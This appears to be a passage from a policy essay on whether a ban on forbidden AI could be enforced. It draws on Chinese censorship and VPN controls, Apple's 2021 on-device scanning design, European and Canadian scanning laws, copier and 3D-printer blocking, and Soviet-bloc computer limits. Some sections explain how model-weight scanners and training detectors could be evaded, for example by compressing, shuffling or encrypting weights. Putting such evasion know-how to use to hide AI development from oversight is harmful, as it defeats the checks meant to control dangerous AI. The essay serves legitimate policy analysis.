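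Officials needed neither a new law nor a court order to get ICEBlock removed. The app had no Android version, and Americans have no general right to install iPhone apps from outside Apple's store, which some other countries require Apple to allow. But Apple did not delete the copies already on people's phones. Americans could also criticize the removal openly and challenge it in court, and few Chinese developers could do either with much hope of success. The case shows that a democratic government can use an app store to stop new downloads within a day. It is weaker evidence about desktop computers, where no single store controls what people can install.

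### Licensed and unlicensed VPNs

Chinese regulations from 1996 require international internet traffic to pass through state-approved gateways and let the police impose fines of up to 15,000 yuan on anyone who uses another route. In January 2017 the industry ministry banned running a cross-border VPN business without its approval. Companies can lease approved lines for their own offices, but the cheap VPN services that individuals buy are usually unlicensed.

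For years the authorities mostly punished people who sold VPN access. In December 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced one seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years in prison. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) wrote in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that China did not sanction citizens for using VPNs. The risk to users has grown since. In 2023, police in the city of Chengde confiscated more than a million yuan that a programmer had earned by working for a foreign company through a VPN.

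In autumn 2026, some universities, hospitals and local agencies went further. *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (China Digital Times, 2026), a timeline based on posts by the activist account "Teacher Li", quotes university notices that call VPN use illegal for any purpose. A college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan (about $25,000) contract for a system that traces visits to foreign sites to individual accounts, profiles users and recognizes at least 200 circumvention services. A student in Zhejiang reported being called in for a talk after opening, without a VPN, the websites of an English exam and two immigration agencies. A college in Xiamen told staff and students to check their own phones and computers for forbidden software and announced spot checks.

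These examples involve particular institutions and come from an activist's collection, which is not a representative sample. But China Digital Times' weekly digest *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) also describes a shift from blocking connections to identifying and catching users. If that is right, it supports critics of an AI ban, who expect controls aimed at a few companies to be extended to individuals once enough people get around them. Most of the new monitoring takes place on networks, though, and the Xiamen checks of people's devices rely on inspectors rather than locked hardware.

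National law may move in the same direction. The Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law on January 31, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit tools and services that help people obtain blocked foreign information, and that serious violations could bring fines of up to 5 million yuan and 15 days' detention. The draft would also require phone makers to deal promptly with unlabeled AI-generated content, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. In mid-February, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* listed the law as not yet enacted.

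### Registration of AI services

China regulates chatbots in much the same way as apps. In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15. Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies should test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of those it should not answer.

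App stores began enforcing the rules before they took effect. Apple removed over a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store in one week that summer, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China to require all apps to share business details*. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 105 built on models already filed. In June 2025 the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign whose targets included unregistered services.

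However, Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures also do not cover a hobbyist who trains a model at home and does not share it. China wants to control what its citizens hear from AI, so it regulates AI that is offered to the public. An AI ban would have to control development, which may happen long before anyone else uses the model.

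### Green Dam

China once tried to put controls on the computer itself. On May 19, 2009, the industry ministry told manufacturers that every new PC sold after July 1 must come with filtering software called Green Dam Youth Escort. According to OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, to let the public use the software for free, the government had bought the rights from a company with little or no reported experience of software on that scale.

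The official purpose of the Green Dam software was to protect children from pornography. In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) found that the program flagged pictures with large areas of skin color and compared web addresses with a blacklist. It also monitored what people typed and closed the program they were using if it found a forbidden phrase, such as an obscenity or a reference to the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Some of the blacklists appeared to come from CyberSitter, an American filter, and the developers had left an old CyberSitter news bulletin among the files.

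Within 12 hours of testing, Wolchok and colleagues also found two security holes. One let any website a user visited take control of the computer, because a very long web address overflowed the memory Green Dam reserved for it. The developers issued a fix within days. Wolchok and colleagues then found another hole in about an hour, because the fix checked the length of each part of a request but not the total length. A nationwide order would have put the same weakness on tens of millions of new PCs a year.

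It was also easy to avoid. Global Voices reported that volunteers who tested it found that it ran only on Windows and had no effect in Firefox. Anyone with the administrator password could uninstall it, and a website soon explained how to reset the password.

On June 30, one day before the deadline, the government postponed the order without setting a new date, as Chan (2009) describes in *China forced to delay Internet censorship measure*. Officials said PC makers needed more time. In August the industry minister, Li Yizhong, said individual buyers could refuse the software, though schools and internet cafés would still have to use it.

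Green Dam failed for several reasons, and it is hard to say which was decisive. Chinese internet users were angry, some academics objected publicly, and the American government complained that the order was a barrier to trade. The software's security holes gave everyone a respectable reason to oppose it. Better programmers could have fixed the holes, and a locked startup process could have stopped users from removing the software. But the political problem would have remained, because Green Dam made censorship visible to people who had hardly noticed it before. China could back down because its network filters already did most of the censoring. A government trying to stop people from training AI offline could not fall back on network filters.

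### Why inconvenience works

The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishment, which fell mostly on journalists, activists and people with large audiences. Flooding means distracting people with other material. Friction means making information slower or more expensive to reach. Roberts (2017) compares it to a tax in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Surveys at the time found that only 3 to 5% of urban residents used a VPN. Among others who knew they could get past the filters, most said they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

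*Censored* (Roberts, 2018) argues that leaks in China's national internet filters, known as the Great Firewall, serve the government better than a perfect barrier would. In one survey, only half of Chinese internet users knew the filters existed, and people rarely protest against filtering when they mistake it for a slow connection.

The best test of this idea is an experiment that Chen and Yang (2018) describe in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used circumvention tools. They assigned the others at random to four groups:

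| Group | Students | Free access past the filters | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

Students given access received 18 months of a fast circumvention service that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up, but only 55% of the access-only group activated it. Chen and Yang had also given some students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video site, and 86% of those students activated it within a week, so the students were not simply ignoring their messages. Fewer than 5% of the access-only students who actively used the circumvention tool regularly read foreign news. Active users mostly visited sites such as Google and YouTube.

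The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect on their reading. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 per quiz by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23% of the group with access and encouragement paid to renew the service.

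The students who began reading foreign news became more critical of the government, but they passed on little of what they learned. When a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship would survive if the government let many more students past the filters, but not if someone also encouraged all of them to read foreign news.

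The experiment covers students at two universities, at a time when punishment for using a VPN was rare. It strongly supports the view that low demand protects Chinese censorship, but it cannot show how people behave when they badly want what the state blocks. Hobbs and Roberts studied one such case, China's sudden block of Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014. Millions of people got VPNs to keep using Instagram. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and some began to read about politics.

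### Whether inconvenience would stop forbidden AI

A government can block a hosted chatbot much as it blocks a foreign newspaper. The chatbot runs on the company's computers, so users have to get around the block every time they ask a question. But an open-weight model only has to be downloaded once. One person with a VPN can download a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, about 20 gigabytes, and pass it on by USB stick. A copied file works as well as the original, so models can spread more easily than the knowledge in Chen and Yang's study, which students passed on poorly because their roommates had to take an interest and remember it.

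Demand is likely to be higher too. Many people already use AI for work, study and entertainment, and nobody needs to pay them to try it, so a chatbot resembles the free video account more than the foreign newspaper. Suddenly banning popular assistants might repeat the Instagram episode by prompting millions of people to learn to run models at home. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would largely avoid this by leaving existing models in use.

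The people who overcome friction also matter more than those it stops. Chinese VPN users tend to be younger, richer and better educated than non-users. At the more selective of Chen and Yang's two universities, 22% of students already used a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at the other. Suppose 10,000 people in a country have the skill and the wish to develop forbidden AI. If they got past the controls at the 3% rate of ordinary city residents, 300 would get through. At the selective university's rate, 2,200 would. Either number would be too many for a coalition that fears even one superintelligence.

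Removing material from the main sharing sites could still help a ban indirectly by slowing algorithmic progress, so that ordinary computers would take longer to become dangerous. Developers build on one another's code, data and published methods, and a researcher who has to hide learns of new ideas later and gets less help. But programmers also get the tools for ordinary work from these sites. When China blocked GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in January 2013, programmers protested and access returned within days. China has blocked Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing models, since 2023, but mirror sites carry much of the same material, and the Chinese company Alibaba runs its own large sharing site.

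The Chinese government has not tried to keep model weights from its citizens. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can change it. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had further trained to answer questions censored in China. Someone in China with enough hardware could run that version offline, where app stores and network filters would not detect it. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a state can control which AI services most people use, but it does not show whether the same methods could stop a determined minority from running or training models in private.

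## Scanning on the device

Client-side scanning uses software on a user's own device to check content or activity against a list of forbidden things and block or report any matches. It could find files that app stores and network filters miss. Police and intelligence agencies have lobbied for it since 2018 because of end-to-end encryption, which hides a message's contents from everyone except its sender and recipient. The company that carries an encrypted message cannot search it on its servers, but a program on the phone can read it before it is encrypted.

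### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple became the first company to propose a concrete design for scanning on the device. American iPhones would check photos for known child-abuse images while uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage. They would not check photos that stayed on the phone, so owners could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos.

The phone first computes a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), slightly cropping or resizing a photo, or turning it black and white, leaves its fingerprint the same. The hashes used in locked startup, by contrast, change completely if one bit of a file changes.

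The phone then uses a method called private set intersection to compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list stored on the device. The phone's owner cannot read the list, and the phone cannot determine whether a photo matched. It attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to every photo, and Apple's servers can remove the outer layer of encryption only if the photo matches the list.

A second layer keeps Apple from reading even the matching vouchers until their number reaches a threshold. Each match gives Apple one share of a secret key. With a threshold of two, the secret could be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share could be another point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so one share reveals nothing about the secret, but two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

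Apple (2021) set the threshold at 30 matches. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, NeuralHash had produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent and an account should have λ of them on average, the chance of exactly 30 is

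P = e^(−λ) × λ^30 / 30!

An account with 10,000 photos has an expected number of false matches, λ, of 0.01. A rule that acted on a single match would wrongly flag about 1% of such accounts, or ten million out of a billion. With a threshold of 30 matches, an account would need about 5.8 million photos before its risk of being wrongly flagged reached one in a trillion.

The assumption that false matches are independent is the weak point, because someone who takes forty nearly identical pictures of the same scene may get forty false matches or none. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed, and that a general image-matching program may not treat all kinds of image alike.

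If the number of matching photos passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check those photos with a different fingerprint, and an employee would then look at low-resolution copies. Apple would only then close the account and notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

### The case against it

Fourteen security researchers, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, replied that October in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They argued that client-side scanning is bulk interception spread over everyone's devices. A wiretap requires a suspect and usually a judge's approval, whereas a scanner on every phone searches everyone, whether or not they are suspected of anything. Antivirus software also scans files, but it does so for the device's owner. The researchers were most concerned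 that only a policy decision keeps such a scanner from searching for other things, and that a photo scanner would need only a software update to search text.

Apple had tried to prevent this. The list would contain only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organizations under different governments had submitted. Every iPhone would get the same list as part of its operating system, so Apple could not give one dissident's phone a different one. Auditors could check how Apple had compiled the list, and Apple promised to refuse any request to add other images.

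Abelson and colleagues described an attack that gets around the rule about two organizations. An attacker alters a real child-abuse image until its fingerprint matches that of an unrelated picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. Both organizations add the image in good faith, and phones then match the protest photo as well. Apple's second fingerprint and its reviewers would probably catch this, since the reviewers would see a protest. But that defense relies on Apple's staff being free to ignore the match, and a government with power over the company might not let them.

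The same weakness could help someone frame an enemy by sending harmless-looking pictures that trigger the scanner. Running the scanner on phones also gives attackers a copy to study. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had published ways to fool NeuralHash. The system also could not detect videos, although most child-abuse material had been video for years.

If a scanner is part of one messaging app, people can avoid it by switching to another. A scanner in the operating system is harder to avoid, but it has access to every app and the same powers as the spyware police install on a suspect's phone. Apple placed its scanner in between, in the code that uploads photos. Abelson and colleagues thought this made the worst attacks much less likely. They praised Apple for publishing the design, but concluded that some of the best engineers in the field had still not produced a trustworthy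 system.

Apple postponed the scanner in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 it explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, which was close to what its critics had argued. It kept a different feature, which warns children about nude pictures in messages without reporting them to Apple or the police.

### Scanning laws in Europe, Britain and Canada

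No Western government has yet made scanning of encrypted messages compulsory, but several have considered it or given themselves related powers.

| Measure | What it does | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU interim regulation | Allows companies to scan unencrypted messages | In force until April 3, 2028 |
| EU permanent regulation | In dispute: voluntary scanning, targeted orders or both | Under negotiation |
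| UK Online Safety Act, section 121 | Lets the regulator order services to use approved scanning technology | Law, but dormant |
| Canada's Bill C-22 | Lets the government require providers to build in means of access | Back in the House of Commons |

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child-abuse material, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have covered encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the explicit duty to scan (Tsai, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, 2025). By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community.

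A leak on December 1 put that agreement in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on the device. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific suspects and require a judge's approval, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiating session is due on December 8.

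Google, Meta, Microsoft and a few others scan unencrypted messages under the interim rules. From February 2027 they must publish how many matches and false positives their scans produce, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). Those figures will be useful because most claims about the accuracy of such scanners, including Apple's, have come from the companies that built them.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child-abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom must wait until the government has approved accuracy standards and a technology has met them. While Parliament was debating the bill, a minister said that Ofcom would issue an order only where scanning was technically feasible. The power is still in the law, so a later government could revive it without a new act.

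Canada's Bill C-22 would let cabinet and the public safety minister impose technical obligations on providers, though it does not order anyone to scan. It would also allow rules requiring providers to keep metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) for up to six months. According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), also by the anoni.net community, the government says that providers may decline any requirement that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability". Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) consider this safeguard too limited in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed the bill 58 to 6 on December 3, after rejecting an amendment to protect encryption. Because the Senate made other changes, the House must vote again. The messaging service Signal has told both chambers that it would leave Canada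 rather than weaken its encryption.

### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Many color copiers already will not copy banknotes, and few people mind. Many notes carry a pattern of small rings called the EURion constellation, which the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified and named in 2002 by experimenting with a copier. A group of central banks also supplies software that detects banknotes, which Adobe has included in Photoshop since 2003. Manufacturers have mostly adopted these systems voluntarily.

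Banknote detection works well because central banks design the notes it has to detect. They can print the same mark on every note, and a counterfeiter who removes the mark makes a worse forgery. There are also few banknote designs, and a false match only blocks a copy, since the machine does not report the user to the police. Detection still stops mainly casual counterfeiters, because free image editors such as GIMP lack the check and professionals can use a printing press.

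### 3D printers and gun parts

Some American lawmakers want 3D printers to block gun parts in a similar way. In 2025 a New York bill proposed background checks for buyers of printers that can make guns, but proposals in early 2026 focused on the printers themselves. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printers sold in the state to have technology that blocks gun parts, and Washington State's HB 2321 would have required similar software. California's AB 2047, as introduced in February 2026, would let shops sell only printers with state-approved blocking technology, and would penalize people who disabled it. None of the three 2026 proposals had become law by the end of March.

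The first technical objection is that a printer usually receives a long list of movements and temperatures, not a labeled picture of an object. A checker has to work out the shape from the movements and then guess what the shape is for. A pistol frame may be recognizable, but many other gun parts are tubes, springs and small brackets. A designer can also disguise a part by splitting it in two, adding material to cut off later, or changing its outline. A checker strict enough to catch altered gun parts would therefore also refuse many plumbing parts and toys.

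Enforcement is also difficult. Many printers run open-source firmware that owners can replace, and hobbyists build printers from ordinary motors and circuit boards. Most printers have small processors that could not analyze complex shapes, so they might have to send each design to a server. Engineers would object to sending confidential designs, and printers would not work offline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others have therefore warned that a blocking rule would push manufacturers toward locked machines.

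Gun parts carry no mark like the one on a banknote, and forbidden AI models would not either, because nobody training a model illegally would add one. A company could, however, mark the weights of its own secret model so that other people's computers would block a stolen copy.

### Looking for forbidden weights

A scanner for AI could search for the weights of particular models, as Apple's searched for particular photos. The simplest version would keep a list of ordinary hashes, but it would fail almost at once. People who run models at home usually compress them, e.g. by rounding each 16-bit weight to one of 16 values. This changes nearly every number in the file, and therefore its hash, but the model still gives much the same answers. Further training also changes the weights.

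It is even possible to rewrite the file without changing the answers at all. Take a tiny network with two units that turns an input x into

output = a₁ × max(0, b₁x) + a₂ × max(0, b₂x)

Swapping the two units, or doubling b₁ and halving a₁, changes the list of numbers but not the output for any x. A layer with a thousand units has more than 10^2,500 possible orderings, and a short program can shuffle the units in seconds.

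A more robust fingerprint, something like NeuralHash for weights, is probably feasible. Later training usually changes a large model's weights only a little relative to their size, so a compressed or retrained copy still resembles the original. Researchers have used this resemblance to identify copied models, and have built measurements that ignore some ways of shuffling the weights. But these methods work best when people aren't trying to hide the copying or know only the simplest tricks. A person could also encrypt the file and decrypt it only while running the model, so the scanner would have to search the computer's memory too.

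Apple's protection against errors would work poorly in a scan for AI models. Its minimum number of matches worked because the system was looking for people with large collections of illegal images. Someone who wants to use a dangerous model needs only one file, so the scanner would have to act on a single match. Splitting the file into thirty pieces and counting matches would help against random errors, but not against false matches with a legal model that descends from the same parent as the forbidden one.

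Designers must also choose whether a scanner blocks forbidden files or reports them. Blocking works offline, but the owner can see immediately whether a disguised file gets through and can keep trying new disguises until one works. Apple's method hides the result from the owner, which makes such testing much harder, but it needs a connection to the company's servers, so disconnecting the computer avoids it completely.

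Even a perfect weight scanner would find only models that officials already knew about, so it would miss any model trained in secret. It might slow the spread of a dangerous model in the days after a leak, as a new antivirus signature can slow the spread of a virus.

### Looking for training

To find new models, the scanner would have to recognize training as it happens. This avoids the problem of disguised files, and classifiers from 2026 can recognize undisguised training from power use and temperature without reading anyone's data. Enforcing a compulsory scanner would also require proof that it was running, for example through remote attestation.

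Suppose that governments put a detector on five billion phones and computers and that it checks each one daily. Let N be the number of devices, f the daily rate of false alarms per device, and D the number of real cases it detects each day. The share of alarms that are correct is

D / (D + N × f)

With one false alarm per million checks, the detector produces 5,000 false alarms a day. If it also finds 1,000 real cases, one alarm in six is correct.

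| False alarms per check | False alarms per day | Correct alarms, if 1,000 cases are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 5 | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 | 17% |
| 1 in a thousand | 5 million | 0.02% |
| 3.06% | 153 million | 0.0007% |

The last row uses the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work on graphics chips for training. The rate across all devices would be lower, because most phones never do anything that resembles AI training, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times lower to reach one in a million.

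The share of correct alarms would also fall as scanning stopped or deterred more unauthorized development. If police shut down the first 1,000 cases and only ten new ones appeared each day, about one alarm in 500 would be correct, and the rest would flag innocent people.

Apple's idea of a threshold is more useful here than in the search for weights, because a large training run lasts for weeks. If errors on different days were independent, requiring alarms on two successive days would cut false alarms from 5,000 a day to about one every 200 days. In practice, a person who renders films every night may set off the alarm repeatedly. The same few thousand people would then cause most of the alarms, and officials could investigate each person once and add an exception. Some of those people could later use the exception to hide a training run.

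Scanning fewer devices is a more reliable way to limit false alarms. Scanning a hundred million gaming cards would produce 100 false alarms a day at a rate of one in a million. With 1,000 real cases, 91% of alarms would be correct. A government would gain little by also scanning phones, as long as phones remained poor at training AI models.

Checking an alarm is also harder than it was for Apple. A reviewer can recognize a child-abuse image in seconds, but an expert might need an hour or more with the code and data to judge whether a training run is illegal. At an hour each, 5,000 false alarms would fill an eight-hour day for 625 experts, all of them reading the files of people who had done nothing wrong.

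### Whether scanners spread to other targets

Critics of scanning expect governments to extend a system built for one purpose to other purposes, and there is good evidence that this happens. The British internet provider BT introduced a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block child-abuse websites. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge did not have to ask whether blocking was possible, since BT was already doing it. In China, Green Dam was officially a pornography filter but also looked for political phrases.

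The negotiations in Brussels involve a milder expansion. At least nine member states want companies to be able to search for new images and for adults grooming children, as well as for known images, according to the cable that the anoni.net community summarizes. The target would still be child abuse, but the search would require software that judges the content of conversations, which is much less reliable than matching known images against a list of fingerprints. Geist notes another expansion in Canada, where Bill C-22 borrows its decryption clause from an American law for telephone carriers and extends it to messaging services, which Congress had excluded.

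Banknote detection is the best evidence that scanning on a device can stay limited to its original purpose. Copiers could in principle refuse a political leaflet, but for more than twenty years the detection has apparently applied only to banknotes. Many color laser printers, however, add tiny yellow dots to every page, which can encode the date and the printer's serial number. Manufacturers added the dots to help catch counterfeiters, but they can also help identify whoever printed a leaked document. Design probably explains this difference better than the intentions of the people who introduced the two systems, since the detector recognizes only money and the dots work on any document.

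Political resistance can also limit scanning. Apple gave up its system, and the EU's Council dropped the duty to scan after years of protest. Both decisions came before the scanners were installed. A company can more easily refuse to build a system than refuse a court order to add one item to an existing scanner's list.

For AI, this makes a scanner that searches files much more dangerous than one that measures power use. Software that compares every file with a secret list could find a banned book as easily as a banned model, which is why an entrenched regime might welcome it. A detector that reads a chip's temperature and power draw can't find a book, though it might be turned against cryptocurrency miners. Fixing the detector permanently in the chip could make it safer still, because nobody could give it a new target. But that would also prevent updates to recognize new ways of disguising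 training, and the 2026 experiments suggest that it would need these often. An updatable detector can keep up with people who evade it, but the public has to trust whoever controls the updates.

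## Soviet-bloc limits on personal computers and the technological lag

The communist governments of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe controlled typewriters and photocopiers because people could use them to reproduce forbidden texts. The KGB, the Soviet security police, could trace a typed page to a particular typewriter. Many officials distrusted personal computers because they could also be used to reproduce forbidden texts. By 1989 the Soviet Union had one personal computer for every 250 in the United States. Uneven restrictions on private computers were only part of the reason for this gap, although some people still attribute it to an outright ban.

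### Typewriters and photocopiers

Sergo Mikoyan, who edited a magazine at a Moscow research institute, recalls in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001) that offices and shops had to give the local KGB a type sample from every typewriter. The KGB traced one illegal journal to the typewriter of an institute director's secretary, who had lent it to her son-in-law. The journal had only a few dozen copies, but five or six young people went to jail for a year.

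The KGB and the Communist Party imposed similar controls on photocopiers in the early 1960s. Mikoyan at first needed written permission from the institute's director or a deputy to copy an article. People bribed the printing section's staff to copy poetry and philosophy, and the bribes went up when the director gave strict orders to stop. Mikoyan describes the usual standard as "not allowed but possible". The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes a Moscow newsroom in 1987 where staff got into the locked copying room after hours. In 1989 the Interior Ministry announced that it would give up control of copying equipment, according to Cobb Technologies, an American copier dealer.

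Romania's controls reached typewriters in people's homes, whereas the Soviet duties Mikoyan describes fell on offices and shops. A decree that took effect on April 28, 1983 required all Romanian citizens to register their typewriters with the police, as Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported at the time. According to Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014), shops did not sell typewriters, and owners had to renew their registration every year and explain why they needed the machines. An account quoted on the blog Far Outliers (2022) adds that owners took their typewriters to the police station each year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys.

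### Whether private computers were illegal

In the mid-1980s, Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reported that the Soviet government had not allowed ordinary citizens to own personal computers and kept the machines in places such as classrooms, where someone could supervise their use. If that was ever a formal ban, it did not last. *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (CIA, 1987), a report on a conference of American experts, cites a December 1985 Radio Liberty article titled "Home Computers Have Gone On Sale". The Soviet magazine *Radio* published plans for a home-built computer, the Micro-80, in 1983 and a simpler design in 1986. Censors would hardly have approved these articles if owning a computer had been a crime.

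Price was a more obvious obstacle. The Agat, a Soviet computer based on the Apple II, cost at least $3,600, according to Time, and a typical worker earned about $2,500 a year. The state also allocated most of the machines, giving priority to research institutes and factories. The official who bought foreign computers for schools said that early deliveries would go to schools that could maintain them.

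The evidence from Poland is contradictory. A commenter on Hacker News claims that it was illegal to own a home computer there and cites a Polish book about a customs office in Gdynia. In 1984 the office refused to license the import of a VIC-20, a cheap American home computer, unless the owner needed it for work. That is evidence that imports required a license, but not that ownership was banned. Another commenter, markwrobel, replied with a passage from Wasiak (2014), in *Playing and Copying*, about a Warsaw bazaar that offered computers, software, repairs and hardware modifications. In July 1986, Atari User (1986) reported that Poland had dropped all restrictions on private imports of personal computers and charged no customs duty on them.

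In Czechoslovakia, the state supervised computer clubs more than computer owners. Švelch explains in *Say it with a Computer Game* that any organized leisure activity needed the backing of an official body, so most computer clubs belonged to the Socialist Union of Youth or to Svazarm, an organization that supported the army. Henry Jenkins' *The Czech Zine Scene (Part 4)* (2017) notes that aviation and hi-fi fans also met under Svazarm's cover. Officials could make life difficult for a club, but its daily activities were apolitical.

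In Radio Prague's *PCs represented threat of potential revolution to Communists, recalls Czech IT expert*, a Czech computer expert says that almost no one was "able and allowed" to have an IBM PC. For most Czechoslovaks, getting a computer was harder than being allowed to have one. Švelch told Velinger (2019) that the Party strongly promoted computing while the planned economy failed to supply the computers. Factories sold the main Czechoslovak models, the IQ 151 and the PMD 85, almost exclusively to schools and other state institutions, and did not make enough even for them.

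### The size of the gap

The figures below do not all count the same things. The Soviet and American totals cover personal computers of every kind. Lawyer (1990), in *Personal computers*, took them from the newsletter of an American association of computer professionals. Švelch's figure for Czechoslovakia is a hobbyists' estimate of home computers only. Inventing Europe's *Computing is for everyone* gives no exact number for Hungary.

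| Country | Date | Computers | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Start of 1989 | 50 million | About 200 |
| Hungary | 1989 | "Hundreds of thousands" | At least 19 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1987 | 100,000 | About 7 |
| Soviet Union | Start of 1989 | 200,000 | 0.7 |

Many of the American computers were old machines that people used for games or hardly at all, so these numbers overstate the gap in useful computing. But a larger share of Soviet machines had slow 8-bit processors.

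American analysts also estimated the gap in years. *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (CIA, 1985) put the lag in hardware at four to ten years. The 1986 conference behind the CIA's later report estimated five to ten years or more for information technology and about five for microelectronics. Earlier in the decade, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* put Soviet magnetic disks about ten years behind. In 1987 the Joint Economic Committee of Congress found a lag of seven to twelve years in many computer applications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet economic plan looks to be too hopeful*. The gap was wider in applications because Soviet factories made less use of the computers they had.

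Soviet officials were no more optimistic than rival intelligence agencies. Yevgeniy Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, wrote around 1985 that the country made only "dozens" of personal computers a year. Another senior academician gave a higher figure of more than 1,300 Agat computers for schools in 1985. IBM had sold 1.5 million personal computers in 1984. Tech Monitor later reported that the academy's vice president had admitted that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only keep the lag from growing.

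### The school computing program of 1985

The Soviet leadership tried to close the gap by teaching computing in schools. In 1985 the Politburo endorsed a plan to put as many as 10 million personal computers into secondary and vocational schools over the next decade or so. That September, ninth graders began a compulsory computing course with about 60 hours of lessons and 100 hours of practical exercises. Schools without computers taught a "computerless" version that covered the theory.

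Most schools had to use that version. Andrey Yershov, a computer scientist who ran several of the projects, estimated that the first stage alone required a million machines in 50,000 classrooms. The CIA counted 1,300 Soviet computers and 200 classrooms with foreign ones for 1985, enough for about 265 schools, less than 1% of the total. The Agat ran 15 to 30% slower than the Apple II, had a noisy disk drive and broke down often. Spare parts were scarce, and few teachers knew how to use a computer.

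By the time of the 1986 conference, the government planned to produce 1.1 million personal computers by 1990 and send 500,000 of them to schools. But at the start of 1989 the whole country had only about 200,000, or 40% of the number planned for schools alone. The program brought the subject to millions of pupils, but many learned programming on paper.

The CIA's 1985 assessment also describes political resistance. A computer with a printer could be used to print samizdat, the illegal literature that Soviet citizens typed and passed on by hand. Factory managers might use computers to show that their production targets made no sense, or to falsify their reports more skillfully. Some officials and scientists therefore preferred large shared machines, which were easier to supervise. The CIA thought this opposition was slowing the program, but considered the shortages of equipment and trained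 teachers more serious.

### What people did anyway

Czechoslovaks who wanted a computer bought one on a rare trip abroad, in a state shop for imported goods or on the black market. The most popular was the British ZX Spectrum, a small machine that used a television as its screen and loaded programs from cassette tapes. Švelch told Kotaku that some buyers hid theirs in chocolate boxes to get them past customs. In 1987 a Czechoslovak manufacturer began selling the public its own copy of the Spectrum, the Didaktik Gama. It sold more than 50,000 of them, but demand was far higher.

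Copies of the Spectrum spread through the rest of the bloc. Soviet hobbyists built them from circuit diagrams they passed around. Even in Romania, where typewriters required police approval, a state factory made a Spectrum copy called the HC-85.

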